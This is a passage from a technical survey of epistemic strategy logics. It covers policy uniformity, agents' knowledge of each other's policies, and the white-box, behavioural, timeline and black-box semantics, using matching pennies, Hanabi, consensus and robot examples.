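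The formula puts ∃s₂ before ∀s₁, so a single policy has to succeed against every s₁. If ∀s₁ came first, the formula would be true even under ordinary uniformity, because "always heads" matches heads and "always tails" matches tails.

Whether s₂ is uniform depends on ∼₂^χ, which depends on player 1's policy, but player 1 does not have a policy yet when ∃s₂ introduces s₂. Berthon and colleagues attach an observation relation to the quantifier. A 2020 version of Strategy Logic by Belardinelli, Lomuscio, Murano and Rubin instead requires a policy to be uniform for every agent that later receives it. Neither method works here, because both impose the requirement before every agent has been assigned a policy. The 2021 semantics lets quantifiers range over all policies, uniform or not, and checks uniformity only after a *group binding* has given every agent its policy.

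The brackets determine what happens when a policy fails the uniformity check. Angle brackets mark policies introduced by "there exists", and if such a policy is not uniform, the claim fails. Square brackets mark policies introduced by "for every", and any that are not uniform are disregarded. Otherwise, a single impossible policy for player 1 could refute a claim about everything player 1 can do.

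Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, leave the requirement out of the semantics. Their logic can describe all the runs that remain possible when only some agents have policies, remove an agent's policy, and refer to the action each agent has just taken. With these additions and knowledge operators, a formula can express that a policy is uniform or memoryless. The user can then choose the requirement case by case, but the formulas are longer.

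Two features of matching pennies make knowledge of a policy unusually powerful. One is that policies are deterministic. If player 1 could toss her coin fairly, player 2 could know this policy and still match only half the time. The other is that player 1 decides everything that is hidden from player 2. In the reviewer and deployer example, the quality of the build is hidden from the deployer, but no agent decides it. A deployer that knows the reviewer's policy can follow "ship good builds, hold bad ones" if the reviewer objects to exactly the bad builds or exactly the good ones. If the reviewer never objects, good/silent and bad/silent are both consistent with its policy, and no uniform policy gives the right result at both, so knowing the reviewer's policy does not help the deployer.

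The same example shows a difficulty with checking for Nash equilibria. Suppose the reviewer objects exactly when a build is bad, and the informed deployer follows "ship good builds, hold bad ones". To check for an equilibrium, we keep the deployer's policy fixed and let the reviewer deviate. If the reviewer switches to never objecting, the deployer's policy is no longer uniform, so the deployer can't follow it. The deviation then counts as failing to achieve the reviewer's goal if the deployer's policy is in angle brackets, and as achieving it if the policy is in square brackets. Neither result depends on whether the reviewer would gain by deviating. The paper rightly lists the existence of Nash equilibria among the properties its logic can express, but to use the usual formula for informed agents, we must decide what the others do when a deviation makes their policies unusable.

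### No change of policy midway

The 2021 semantics covers only a fragment of Strategy Logic, called the flat fragment with Boolean goals. Each binding in this fragment assigns policies to all agents at once, and no binding may appear inside a temporal operator, so agents cannot switch policies during a run. A formula can combine several complete bindings with "and", "or" and "not", which is enough to express equilibria and distributed synthesis.

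Binding all agents together makes the postponed uniformity check possible, because that check needs the complete assignment. Later changes are banned because, if agents could switch policies, it would be unclear what it means to know another agent's policy. An agent might know only the other's current policy and believe the other has followed it from the start, or it might know the whole sequence of policies. The paper considers both readings possible and leaves them for future work.

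Under the first reading, an agent could "know" a contradiction. In a longer example with many builds, the reviewer might at first object to bad builds and later switch to never objecting. Suppose the deployer remembers an objection, knows only the current policy and assumes that it has always applied. The real history now contradicts that policy. Since ∼_a^χ relates a history that contradicts a known policy to no history, not even itself, the deployer would consider no history possible, and K_deployer φ would be true for every φ, including contradictions. Sierra Miranda and Studer, whose logic has the same feature, prove that knowledge implies truth only for agents that do not "know" a contradiction, provided that what the model lists about who knows whose policies is true. If agents never switch policies, the problem can arise only when one agent reasons about another's knowledge.

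### Policies as part of the state

In the 2021 semantics, the modeller supplies the sets A_a as input, and they stay the same for the whole formula. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, had already designed a logic in which a formula can specify whose policies each agent knows. A state of the system consists of a state of the environment, each agent's local state (what the agent currently observes) and each agent's policy. Every agent chooses a policy at the start of a run and keeps it.

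K_i φ is then true if φ is true at every point, in any run, where agent i has the same local state. The agents' policies may differ between these points, so an agent doesn't automatically know even its own policy. Because each run includes the agents' policies, its past and future cannot follow different policies, as they could in the earlier versions of Strategy Logic.

To add this knowledge back, Huang and van der Meyden introduce the name σ(i) for agent i's policy and allow it wherever an agent's name can appear in a knowledge operator. The main operator is D_G, *distributed knowledge*, which describes what the members of a group G could deduce by pooling their information. Including σ(i) in G adds agent i's policy to the pooled information. D_{i, σ(i)} φ means that agent i can deduce φ from its observation and its own policy. D_{i, σ(i), σ(j)} φ means that it could deduce φ if it also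 knew agent j's policy.

Their security example has a sender with a secret bit, a receiver, an eavesdropper and an encryption agent. The encryption agent combines the secret with a key bit by exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and puts the result on an open channel. It has two possible actions: use the key bit as it is, or flip it first. The receiver sees the key and the channel, and the eavesdropper sees only the channel. Here are two policies for the encryption agent:

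| Secret | Key | Sent if the agent never flips the key | Sent if the agent flips the key when it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If everyone knows that the agent never flips the key, the system works as intended. The eavesdropper learns nothing, because either secret could produce a 0 or a 1 on the channel, while the receiver can use the key to undo the encryption. The policy in the last column always sends the secret unencrypted. This policy is legitimate for the encryption agent because the agent can see the key.

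If the encryption agent can follow any uniform policy, the eavesdropper never learns anything about the secret, because it always considers it possible that the agent never flips the key. A check that uses K for the eavesdropper therefore passes. With D_{eavesdropper, σ(encryption agent)} in place of K, the check fails, because in some runs an eavesdropper that knew the policy could read off the secret. Huang and van der Meyden take the idea from Wittbold and Johnson, who argued that an attacker may well know such a policy, for instance because the attacker planted it as a virus. Without the policy, the receiver doesn't know whether to decrypt with the key or the flipped key, so it learns nothing about the secret from the key alone.

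Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was a stricter definition of security, under which everything the low-security side can observe must be compatible with every policy of the high-security side. Huang and van der Meyden can write this as a formula because their quantifier ∃x ranges over whole states, policies included. The expression e_σ(j)(x) means that agent j's policy is the same here as in state x. The formula

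∃x (e_σ(j)(x) ∧ K_i e_σ(j)(x))

therefore means that agent i knows agent j's policy. The 2021 logic has no such formula. It takes the answer as given, whereas Huang and van der Meyden can let a model checker work it out. The formula is very demanding, though, since i has to know what j would do in every state, including states that the run never reaches.

Their logic is also more flexible about hypothetical changes of policy. No agent switches policies within a run, but a formula can move to a different run that passes through the same state of the environment. For example, an ATL formula can express that agent A can ensure both that p is always true and that A and B together can always still achieve q. In standard ATL, A may abandon its first policy when it joins B. Some researchers object that A's choice should be binding. Huang and van der Meyden's logic can express both readings. The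 two formulas differ only in whether an inner knowledge operator includes σ(A), which holds A's policy fixed. The 2021 logic can express neither, because the second ability appears inside "always".

In exchange, Huang and van der Meyden give their agents no memory, because model checking would be undecidable with perfect recall. The agents choose actions and draw conclusions from the current observation alone. Knowing a policy also doesn't help them choose actions. In matching pennies, the operator D_{2, σ(1)} correctly expresses that player 2 could deduce which side of player 1's coin is up. But player 2's uniform policies still have to treat H and T alike, because Huang and van der Meyden define uniformity by observations only. The 2021 logic, by contrast, can express that player 2 acts on the knowledge and wins.

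### Knowing the action without the policy

Huang and van der Meyden also allow policies that leave several actions open. Their encryption agent may, for instance, follow the policy "flip the key or don't", and an eavesdropper that knows this policy still doesn't know what the agent did. Naumov and Yuan (2021), in *Intelligence in strategic games*, study agents that have information about actions in advance. They start from *know-how* strategies, which are policies that an agent has and, unlike the robber in front of the safe, knows *de re*. They then consider coalitions that can also base their choice on intelligence about what their opponents are about to do.

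Both running examples show that knowing an agent's action differs from knowing its policy. If player 1 decides by a fair toss, player 2 can match the coins with intelligence about player 1's action, but knowing the policy would not help. The deployer already sees whether the reviewer objects, so it gains nothing from intelligence about that action and needs the reviewer's policy to interpret what it sees. The two kinds of knowledge coincide when the opponent's policy is deterministic and the agent knows everything the opponent bases its choice on, because the policy then determines the action.

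Neither of the other two logics has an operator for this. In the 2021 logic, a modeller would have to split each round of the game in two, so that the opponents move first and the coalition sees their actions. Naumov and Yuan build the intelligence into the operator for coalition power, so the game can stay as it is. Their main technical result is also of a different type, a sound and complete logical system for this operator together with distributed knowledge, in games with imperfect information. "Sound" means that the system proves only formulas that are true in all such games, and "complete" means that it proves all of them. Such a system establishes general laws about intelligence and ability, whereas model checking determines whether a formula is true in one game.

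## Knowing that others know each other's policies

When the reviewer stays silent about a good build, a deployer that knows the reviewer's policy can infer that the build is good. But the reviewer can count on this inference only if it knows that the deployer knows its policy. The 2021 logic cannot model a case where the deployer knows the reviewer's policy but the reviewer doesn't know that it does, because the sets A_a are the same in every situation that an agent considers possible.

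Sierra Miranda and Studer replace these sets with an *information perspective* I, which is a set of sequences of agents. If I contains the sequence ab, agent a knows b's policy. If it contains abc, a knows that b knows c's policy, and so on for longer sequences. Sierra Miranda and Studer assume that agents know their own policies and know what they know, so no agent appears twice in a row in a sequence.

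Here d stands for the deployer and r for the reviewer. The perspective {dr} describes a deployer that has read the reviewer's documentation without the reviewer's knowledge. In {dr, rdr}, the reviewer knows that the deployer has read it. In {rdr}, the reviewer wrongly thinks that the deployer has read it. A perspective I is called *truthful* if it contains no such errors, meaning that removing the first agent from any sequence of three or more agents in I gives another sequence in I.

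### What an agent considers possible

The definition of knowledge uses two sets that depend on I. The set I_a contains the agents whose policies a knows, which are a itself and every agent b for which ab is in I. The set I[a] is I from a's point of view. It contains every sequence w for which aw is in I, plus all the sequences in I that start with a. If I is {dr, rdr}, then I[r] is also {dr, rdr}, but I[d] is only {dr}, because the deployer doesn't know that the reviewer knows the deployer has read the reviewer's policy.

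A state (χ, I, ρ) consists of an assignment of policies, an information perspective and a history. In this state, agent a considers the state (χ′, I′, ρ′) possible, written (χ, I, ρ) ⊴_a (χ′, I′, ρ′), if all of these conditions hold:

- χ and χ′ give the same policy to every agent in I_a.
- I[a] ⊆ I′, so everything a knows about who knows whose policy is also true in the other state.
- ρ ∼_a ρ′, so a cannot tell the histories apart by observation.
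- ρ follows the policies that χ gives to the agents in I_a, and ρ′ follows the policies that χ′ gives to the agents in I′_a.

The formula K_a φ is true in a state if φ is true in every state that agent a considers possible there. The logic also has an operator C_G for common knowledge in a group G. The formula C_G φ is true in a state if φ is true in every state we can reach from it by a chain of steps, where each step leads to a state that some member of G considers possible. For example, the first step may lead to a state that a considers possible, and the second to a state that b considers possible from there.

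The conditions on policies and histories serve the same purpose as in the 2021 logic. Unlike in that logic, the perspective can also vary, so agents can be uncertain about each other's information.

### A hint that relies on an inference

In Hanabi, the players build stacks of cards together, starting each stack with a 1. They see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints. Suppose it is a's turn, followed by b's and then c's. Player a sees that b's leftmost card is a 1 and that c has a 2. If a tells b about the 1, b will play it. A better move, which Hanabi players call a *finesse*, is to tell c about the 2. Player b should then infer that she has the 1 that must come first. She plays it and c plays the 2, so one hint leads to two correct plays.

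Sierra Miranda and Studer model a's turn with two possible starting positions, one where b has a 1 and one where she doesn't. Let p mean that b has a 1. In either position, a can tell c about the 2 or tell b truthfully whether she has a 1. Everyone sees which hint a gives, but b cannot tell the positions apart unless the hint is about her card. Player a's policy is to tell c about the 2 if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that she has no 1.

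Suppose b has a 1, and a gives the hint to c. Two histories fit b's observations, because a could also have given this hint if b had no 1. If ba is in I, b knows a's policy, which rules out the history in which b has no 1, so K_b p is true. If ba is not in I, b also considers a policy under which a always gives the hint to c, whether or not b has a 1, so K_b p is false.

Before giving the hint, a would like to know that it will work. The formula for this is

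K_a X K_b p

and its truth depends on the sequence aba. If I contains aba, then I[a] contains ba, and so does every perspective that a considers possible. In each of those states b will draw the inference, so the formula is true. If I contains ba but not aba, the hint would still work, but a considers I[a] itself possible, and this perspective lacks ba. There, b doesn't know a's policy and learns nothing about her card, so K_a X K_b p is false.

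| Information perspective | After the hint, b knows that she has a 1 | Before the hint, a "knows" that b will know |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ba nor aba | no | no |
| ba but not aba | yes | no |
| Both ba and aba | yes | yes |
| aba but not ba | no | yes |

The last row follows from the same calculation, though it is not one of the paper's examples. It describes a player who relies on an inference that her partner can't make. The perspective is not truthful, so what a "knows" here is false.

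The example covers only half of the finesse, because the model ends before b plays a card. To be confident that c's 2 will become playable, a must also expect b to act on what she has inferred. The paper supplies this part of b's policy informally, as a convention for choosing which card to play. A longer model would therefore need the sequence ab as well.

Player a can also avoid the problem by telling b about the 1 directly. Player b then knows p whatever I contains, because she can tell this hint from the others. Likewise, a reviewer that could attach a reliable statement of the build's quality would not have to worry about what the deployer had read. Knowledge of policies is valuable in Hanabi because direct hints are scarce.

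### Introspection

Logicians usually assume two principles about what agents know of their own knowledge. *Positive introspection*, K_a φ → K_a K_a φ, means that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. *Negative introspection*, ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ, means that if an agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't.

Positive introspection holds for every information perspective. Every sequence in I that starts with a is also in I[a], so agent a keeps its information in every state that it considers possible. It therefore already considers possible any state that it would consider possible from one of those states.

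Negative introspection fails in the small game from the previous section, where a's policy makes p true next and b knows this only if it knows the policy. Let I be empty, so that K_b X p is false. Then I[b] is also empty, and therefore a subset of {ba}. Agent b therefore considers a state possible in which it knows a's policy and K_b X p is true, so it doesn't know that K_b X p is actually false.

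This result is odd, because one would expect an agent to notice that it has no information about a policy. It comes from the condition I[a] ⊆ I′, which sets a minimum for what a knows in the states it considers possible, but no maximum. Sierra Miranda and Studer recover negative introspection when all policies are common knowledge among all agents, because I then contains every sequence and no perspective can contain more.

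A smaller change, adding the condition I′[a] = I[a], would also work. Agent a would then consider only states in which it has exactly the information it actually has, and negative introspection would hold for every perspective. The results about Hanabi would still hold, because the alternative states in those arguments satisfy the new condition. The 2021 logic satisfies both principles for a similar reason, since A_a never varies and so no agent can be wrong or unsure about whose policies it knows. Negative introspection therefore fails because of one modelling choice, and a logic can preserve it while still allowing uncertainty about other agents' information.

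### Agreement and common knowledge

The finesse needs only a few levels of knowledge, but some tasks need all of them. In the *binary consensus* problem, two agents each start with 0 or 1 and must agree on one of these values. Sierra Miranda and Studer count the agents as agreeing only if the chosen value is common knowledge between them.

The model starts after agents a and b have exchanged their values over a reliable channel, so it is common knowledge that one agent has 0 and the other has 1. Agent a then chooses either the smaller or the larger value. Agent b cannot see a's action or tell the resulting positions apart. Suppose a's policy is to choose the smaller value, and let p mean that a has chosen 0. The theorem is that p is common knowledge if and only if a's policy is. This requires I to contain the infinite list ba, aba, baba, ababa and so on.

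The proof matches each sequence with a formula. The sequence ba corresponds to K_b p, aba to K_a K_b p, and baba to K_b K_a K_b p. Suppose baba is missing from I:

1. Agent b considers a state possible whose perspective lacks aba.
2. In that state, a considers a state possible whose perspective lacks ba.
3. In that state, b doesn't know a's policy and considers it possible that a chose 1.

So K_b K_a K_b p is false and p is not common knowledge. The same argument works for a missing sequence of any length. If no sequence is missing, then none is missing in any state that a chain of steps can reach, and p is true in all of these states.

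The abstract's summary of this result as a proof that "common knowledge of strategies is necessary to solve the consensus problem" is too broad, because the theorem depends on b having no other way to find out what a chose. Suppose a announces its choice, which we can model by letting b tell a's two actions apart. Then only the actual history fits either agent's observations, so every chain of steps leads to a state in which p is true. The choice is common knowledge even if I is empty and b knows nothing about a's policy.

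An announcement is also natural to add here, because the model already assumes a channel that made the two starting values common knowledge, and one more message over that channel would be enough. But if the message could get lost without agent a noticing, the announcement alone would not produce common knowledge. Even if agent b received the message and knew the choice, a would consider it possible that b had received nothing.

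The other direction of the theorem also depends on the set-up. Agent a bases its choice only on values that both agents know, so anyone who knows its policy can work out its choice. If a chose according to a coin that only a could see, its policy could be common knowledge while its choice remained hidden from b. In Hanabi, by contrast, everyone sees a's action, and b needs to know a's policy to work out what a saw. Announcing a's action can replace knowledge of its policy in the consensus model, but in Hanabi the action is already public, so only an announcement about the card would help.

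### Checking formulas about who knows whose policy

If a formula of this logic doesn't contain the common-knowledge operator, an algorithm can decide whether it is true in a given state, even though there are infinitely many histories, policies and information perspectives. The only temporal operator is X, which looks one step ahead, so a formula with m nested X operators, evaluated after n steps, concerns histories of at most n + m steps. There are finitely many of these, and what the policies prescribe after longer histories doesn't affect whether the formula is true.

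To limit the number of information perspectives to check, Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that a formula with knowledge operators nested k deep can't depend on sequences of more than k + 2 agents. The formula K_a X K_b p has depth 2, so the algorithm can ignore sequences of more than four agents. The number of perspectives is then finite but still large. Three agents can form 42 sequences of two to four agents, which gives 2⁴² perspectives, or about 4.4 trillion. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the problem is decidable but give no bound on its complexity, and a practical algorithm would have to avoid checking all these perspectives one by one.

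It is not known whether the problem is decidable with the common-knowledge operator. Cutting off long sequences fails because, by the consensus theorem, C_G p can depend on sequences of every length. One possible approach is to allow only perspectives that have a finite description, made up of a finite set of sequences and a rule that certain agents' policies are common knowledge. Adding "until" as well would make the problem undecidable in general, since model checking with perfect recall is already known to be undecidable for distributed systems when the language contains both "until" and common knowledge.

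Another open question is whether the method still works if agents can consider only truthful perspectives possible. The current logic lets them consider untruthful ones even when I is truthful. In the Hanabi example with I empty, b considers the perspective {aba} possible, in which a wrongly relies on b to understand the hint. If the logic excluded such perspectives, the decidability proof would not work without changes, because it combines two perspectives into a larger one that may not be truthful.

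The logic also has no quantifiers over policies, so it can describe what agents know under a given profile but can't express that a suitable profile exists. In a later version of the paper, Sierra Miranda and Studer list an extension to Strategy Logic as future work and mention that Luo and Studer are preparing a paper with the first steps.

### Teams playing against nature

If agreement only meant ending up with the same value, the two agents in the consensus problem would not need to know anything about each other's policies, because a designer could give both the rule "take the smaller value". *Knowledge-based strategies for multi-agent teams playing against Nature* (Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg, 2022) studies when a designer can succeed this way. Its agents share a goal, cannot send each other messages, and play against "nature", which picks the next position whenever a joint action allows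 more than one. The designer knows the game and gives each agent a policy before play begins.

The paper distinguishes four cases, according to whether the agents know each other's policies and whether they see each other's actions. Seeing actions can determine whether the team can win. In one example, nature goes left or right, and only the first agent sees which. The first agent must match nature's choice, and then the second agent must match the first agent's. If the second agent sees the first agent's action, it can copy it. If it doesn't, no pair of policies guarantees success. Knowing the first agent's policy doesn't help, because that policy is to copy nature, and the second agent can't see what nature did.

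Knowing each other's policies, by contrast, apparently does not affect whether a winning profile exists. Gurov and colleagues credit this observation to Dietmar Berwanger and support it with an informal argument. The designer can work out in advance what each agent would infer from the others' policies and write the resulting action into that agent's policy. As Puchala observed, the agents can then rely on each other's policies without knowing them.

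This is consistent with the result about matching pennies, where player 2 could win only by knowing player 1's policy. There, player 2 needed one policy that succeeded against everything player 1 might do, while here the designer chooses all the policies together. The argument doesn't cover specifications that mention knowledge, such as "ship only when you know the build is good".

### Building knowledge into the game

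Gurov and colleagues mainly study *knowledge-based* policies, which choose an action according to what the agent currently knows. At the first level, an agent's knowledge is the set of positions it considers possible. At the second level, it also includes what the agent knows about the other agents' first-level knowledge, and so on. Gurov and colleagues concentrate on the case where agents don't know each other's policies or see each other's actions.

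The running example is a pair of robots that must lift a cup of acid. Both robots first grab the cup, which gives them either a good grip or a bad one. If both squeeze, the grip becomes or stays good. They must lift at the same moment with a good grip, or the acid will spill. Only robot 0 has a sensor that detects the quality of the grip.

To find knowledge-based policies, the authors transform the game into a new one whose positions record what each agent knows:

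1. *Projection*: Make a separate game for each agent, with only that agent's actions and observations. The other agents' actions become part of what nature might do.
2. *Expansion*: In each of these games, replace the positions with sets of positions. Each set contains whatever the agent considers possible after what it has done and seen.
3. *Composition*: Put the separate games back together. Each new position now consists of one set for each agent. Remove the combinations whose sets have no position in common, and the transitions that match nothing in the original game.
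4. *Partition*: Define the new observation relations. An agent cannot tell two new positions apart if its own set is the same in both.

For the robots, the transformed game has these positions between the grab and the lift:

| Stage | Robot 0 considers possible | Robot 1 considers possible | What both should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a grab that gave a bad grip | bad | bad or good | squeeze |
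| After a grab that gave a good grip | good | bad or good | squeeze |
| After squeezing | good | good | lift |

Robot 1 now has all the information it needs. It squeezes while it is unsure about the grip and lifts once it knows that the grip is good. Robot 0 has the better sensor, but no policy that depends only on its first-level knowledge can always choose the right action. Robot 0 knows that the grip is good both after a lucky grab and after squeezing, and it should squeeze in the first case but lift in the second.

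Applying the construction again, to the transformed game, solves the problem. Robot 0's knowledge now includes what robot 1 considers possible, so robot 0 can squeeze when it knows that robot 1 is unsure and lift when it knows that robot 1 knows the grip is good. A third application produces a game with the same structure as the second. The construction has therefore *stabilised*, and higher levels of knowledge would give the robots no new options.

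The robots could also succeed without reasoning about each other's knowledge, because the profile "grab, squeeze, lift" always works and a robot only has to count to three to follow it. Second-level knowledge is necessary here only because a knowledge-based policy isn't allowed to consult the step count directly. The paper proves that every knowledge-based policy found in this way corresponds to an ordinary policy with finite memory, and suggests that the knowledge-based form is easier to explain to people. For example, "squeeze while the other robot is unsure" includes a reason for squeezing, which a table of memory states would not.

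A single application of the construction can make the game exponentially larger, and some games never stabilise under repeated application. The search for a winning profile always ends for a fixed level of knowledge, but if the level has no limit, the search may run forever when no winning profile exists.

The first application can also introduce runs that were impossible in the original game, because it estimates each agent's knowledge separately. A winning profile may then appear to fail. This cannot happen if the agents could always identify the actual position by pooling their knowledge. In the cup game, robot 0 could identify the position alone, and in any game the condition holds from the second application onwards.

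The construction can miss a winning profile even in a game that has stabilised. In a variant of the example, the cup may first have to be turned the right way round. The robots can win if robot 1 waits one step while robot 0 turns the cup where necessary, and then both lift. But no knowledge-based policy of this type wins, at any level. Robot 1 does not see the cup's orientation or robot 0's action, so waiting does not change its knowledge, and a policy that depends only on that knowledge must make it wait again.

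If robot 1 knew that robot 0 turns the cup whenever necessary, it could infer after one step that the cup was ready. A policy based only on robot 1's knowledge needs this inference, although the designer can avoid it by having robot 1 wait once and then lift. Gurov and colleagues note that when agents know each other's policies, the way they update their knowledge may have to depend on those policies, but they define the update only for agents that don't know them. An older construction by Berwanger, Kaiser and Puchala covers agents that know each other's policies, but Gurov and colleagues point out that the game it produces is generally infinite, so the construction may never finish.

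## Choosing a policy in response to the whole of another policy

The truth of a formula can depend on which policies are visible to whom even if the formula has no knowledge operator. In Strategy Logic, "for every policy x there is a policy y" allows a different y for each x. A policy specifies what its agent would do after every history, including histories that never occur, so y can depend on those parts of x too. Someone who reads x in advance can choose y in this way, but an agent that only watches x in action cannot.

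### Matching a verdict that nobody gives

Suppose a dispatcher sends a build to one of two reviewers, who then approves or rejects it. All three agents see everything that happens. Reviewer 1 follows x and reviewer 2 follows y. Write A(u, x, y) for "the build ends up approved when the dispatcher follows u". The formula

∀x ∃y ∀u ∀v [A(u, x, y) ↔ A(v, x, y)]

means that, whatever reviewer 1's policy is, reviewer 2 has a policy that makes the verdict independent of where the dispatcher sends the build. Under the usual semantics it is true. If x approves a build sent to reviewer 1, let y approve a build sent to reviewer 2, and if x rejects, let y reject.

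When the dispatcher sends a new build to reviewer 2, reviewer 1 never acts, so the history is "new build, sent to reviewer 2" whatever reviewer 1's policy x is. If reviewer 2 has only this history to go on, it must give the same verdict for every x, and some x would have given the opposite verdict. To match x, reviewer 2 or its designer has to know what verdict x would have given if the dispatcher had sent the build to reviewer 1.

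*Dependences in Strategy Logic* (Gardy, Bouyer and Markey, 2017) uses a game of the same shape with a slightly different formula. Both formulas compare two runs, so they have two *goals*. A goal is an assignment of policies to all agents followed by an LTL formula. Mogavero and colleagues proved that if a formula has only one goal and agents see everything, access to the unrealised parts of x does not affect whether the formula is true.

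The result for one goal does not carry over to agents with limited information, as a guessing game shows. Agent b guesses heads or tails, and agent a then places a coin. If a sees the guess, its policy x can be "place the opposite of whatever b guessed". The formula "for every x there is a policy y for b that guesses correctly" is then false, even if b has read x. If a cannot see the guess, this x is not uniform, because it requires different actions in situations that a cannot tell apart. The formula is then true, but b needs to know x's future action to guess correctly.

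### Behavioural policies

Mogavero and colleagues use *dependence maps* to control what y may depend on. A dependence map takes a policy for each "for every" variable and returns a policy for each "there is" variable. Each returned policy may depend only on variables that come earlier in the formula. Logicians call these maps Skolem functions. A formula is true in the usual sense exactly if some dependence map makes the rest of the formula true whatever policies the map is given. Restricting the maps therefore gives a stricter semantics.

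Their *elementary* maps, which later papers call *behavioural*, work one history at a time. The action y prescribes after a history may depend on what x prescribes after the same history, but not on what x would do later or on another branch. Gardy and colleagues also let it depend on what x prescribed earlier in that history. The restriction removes most maps. With two actions and three histories, there are 8 policies and therefore 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) ways to assign a y to each x, but only 4³ = 64 of these work one history at a time.

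*A Behavioral Hierarchy of Strategy Logic* (Mogavero, Murano and Sauro, 2014) justifies the restriction on the grounds that an agent cannot easily carry out a policy that depends on other agents' future or counterfactual moves, which it cannot predict. The restriction also simplifies the mathematics, because it lets one replace a quantifier over policies with quantifiers over actions, one for each history, as *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (2012) explains.

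For formulas with one goal, this simplification does not change whether they are true, because the usual and behavioural semantics agree. Model checking One-Goal Strategy Logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*, although the logic can express more. Mogavero and colleagues also show that deciding whether a One-Goal formula is true in some model is 2EXPTIME-complete, whereas for full Strategy Logic this is undecidable. But a formula with one goal cannot express a Nash equilibrium, because that requires comparing several runs.

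Gardy and colleagues were the first to identify that, with several goals, a formula and its negation can both be false under the behavioural semantics. The dispatcher formula is false because y cannot use x's verdict on the other branch. Its negation means that reviewer 1 has a policy x such that, for every y, the dispatcher can make a difference to the verdict. This is also false, because for any x, some y gives the same verdict. So if a model checker reports "false" under this semantics, it has not established that the negation is true.

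When a formula has a single goal, either the formula or its negation is true. Gardy and colleagues prove this by turning the formula into a game between two players. The first chooses actions for the "there is" variables and the second for the "for every" variables, in the order of the quantifiers. The LTL goal becomes a *parity condition*, a type of winning condition for infinite games under which one player always has a memoryless winning policy. The formula is true if the first player has the winning policy, and its negation is true if the second player does.

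### Using the past of every policy

Gardy and colleagues propose a more permissive restriction, the *timeline* semantics. It allows everything the behavioural semantics allows, and also lets y depend on what all "for every" policies prescribed at earlier points of the current history, including those that come later in the formula. They consider this realistic because agents base their decisions on what they have observed.

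One of their own examples casts doubt on that. Player 1 moves to position a or b, and player 2 then makes either p or q true. The formula

∃y ∀x ∃x′ [(1, x)(2, y) F p ∧ (1, x′)(2, y) F q]

is false under the usual semantics. To reach p against every x, y must choose p at both a and b, which leaves no x′ that leads to q. Under the timeline semantics the formula is true. Player 2 chooses p at the position that x moves to and q at the other one, and x′ moves to the other one. But in the run with x′, nobody follows x. Player 2 sees only where player 1 actually went, and still has to know where x would have gone. The timeline semantics therefore gives player 2 more information than it could observe in that run.

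The timeline semantics has a computational advantage. Gardy and colleagues identify a fragment for which model checking under this semantics is 2EXPTIME-complete and exactly one of a formula and its negation is true. A formula belongs to the fragment if it passes a test on every two patterns of achieved and failed goals that make it true. When the two patterns swap their results for any subset of the goals, at least one of the new patterns must also make the formula true. A plain "and" or a plain "or" of goals passes this test. The dispatcher formula fails because it is true when both goals succeed and when both fail, but swapping the results for one goal produces two patterns in which exactly one goal succeeds, and the formula is false in both. The usual formula for Nash equilibrium also fails.

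### A game that evaluates the formula

Behavioural policies can still respond to what another agent is doing at the same moment. In matching pennies with simultaneous moves, the formula

∀s₁ ∃s₂ (1, s₁)(2, s₂) X m

means that for every policy of player 1, player 2 has one that makes the coins match. It is true under the behavioural semantics, because s₂ can copy the action that s₁ is prescribing right now. Player 2 could not actually do this without being told player 1's policy or action.

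Fijalkow, Maubert and colleagues (2022), in *Public and Private Affairs in Strategic Reasoning*, therefore define a semantics in which s₂ may not depend on s₁ at all. They call the usual semantics *white-box*, because it treats policies as if agents broadcast them, and the new one *black-box*. They define both by a game between two imaginary players. Eloise tries to show that the formula is true, and Abelard tries to show that it is false. A position in this game records the policies chosen so far, which agent follows which policy, the history, the part of the formula still to be evaluated, and which player is currently defending it. The moves depend on the form of that part:

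- ¬φ: the players swap roles, and the other one now defends φ.
- φ ∨ ψ: the defender picks φ or ψ.
- ∃s φ: the defender picks a policy for s.
- (a, s) φ: agent a starts to follow s, and nobody has a choice. A similar operator releases an agent from its policy.
- E φ: the defender picks a run that is consistent with the policies that agents currently follow.
- X φ: the game moves one step along that run.
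- φ U ψ: the defender either claims that ψ is true now, or claims that φ is true now and moves one step along the run with φ U ψ still to be shown. A defender who postpones ψ forever loses.
- A proposition: the game ends. The defender wins if the proposition is true at the current position.

The operator E comes from Knight and Maubert's branching-time version of Strategy Logic, which has the same expressive power as the original. The original expresses "some run" by quantifying over policies for the remaining agents. Fijalkow and colleagues avoid this because they change what those quantifiers mean.

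In the matching-pennies formula, ∀s₁ is short for ¬∃s₁¬, so the game goes as follows:

1. Eloise starts as the defender, and the first negation makes Abelard the defender.
2. Abelard picks s₁, for example "heads".
3. The second negation makes Eloise the defender again, and she picks s₂.
4. Players 1 and 2 start to follow s₁ and s₂. This determines the run, so there is no need for E.
5. The game moves one step along the run, and Eloise wins if the coins match.

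Under the white-box semantics, Eloise sees Abelard's choice and copies it, so she can always win and the formula is true. Under the black-box semantics, she does not see the policies chosen for "for every" variables, so she must pick the same s₂ whatever Abelard picked. He can beat "heads" with "tails" and "tails" with "heads", so the formula is false.

Here is what the different semantics allow in a formula that begins with ∀x ∃y:

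| What y's action after history h may depend on | White-box | Behavioural | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history h itself | yes | yes | yes |
| What x prescribes after h | yes | yes | no |
| What x prescribes after continuations of h | yes | no | no |
| What x prescribes on other branches | yes | no | no |

An agent with a black-box policy can therefore react to what other agents have done. For example, the deployer that ships when the reviewer stays silent is reacting to the reviewer's action, but its policy does not depend on the reviewer's policy.

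Hiding Abelard's choices does not stop Eloise from coordinating the policies she chooses. Fijalkow and colleagues illustrate this with two cops and a robber who each go left or right at the same moment. The cops succeed if at least one goes the same way as the robber. The formula "there are policies s₁ and s₂ for the cops such that, for every policy of the robber, they catch her" is true under both semantics, because Eloise sends one cop left and the other right. This result is appropriate if one designer instructs both cops. As with ATL's coalition formulas, though, it does not mean that separate designers would pick compatible policies.

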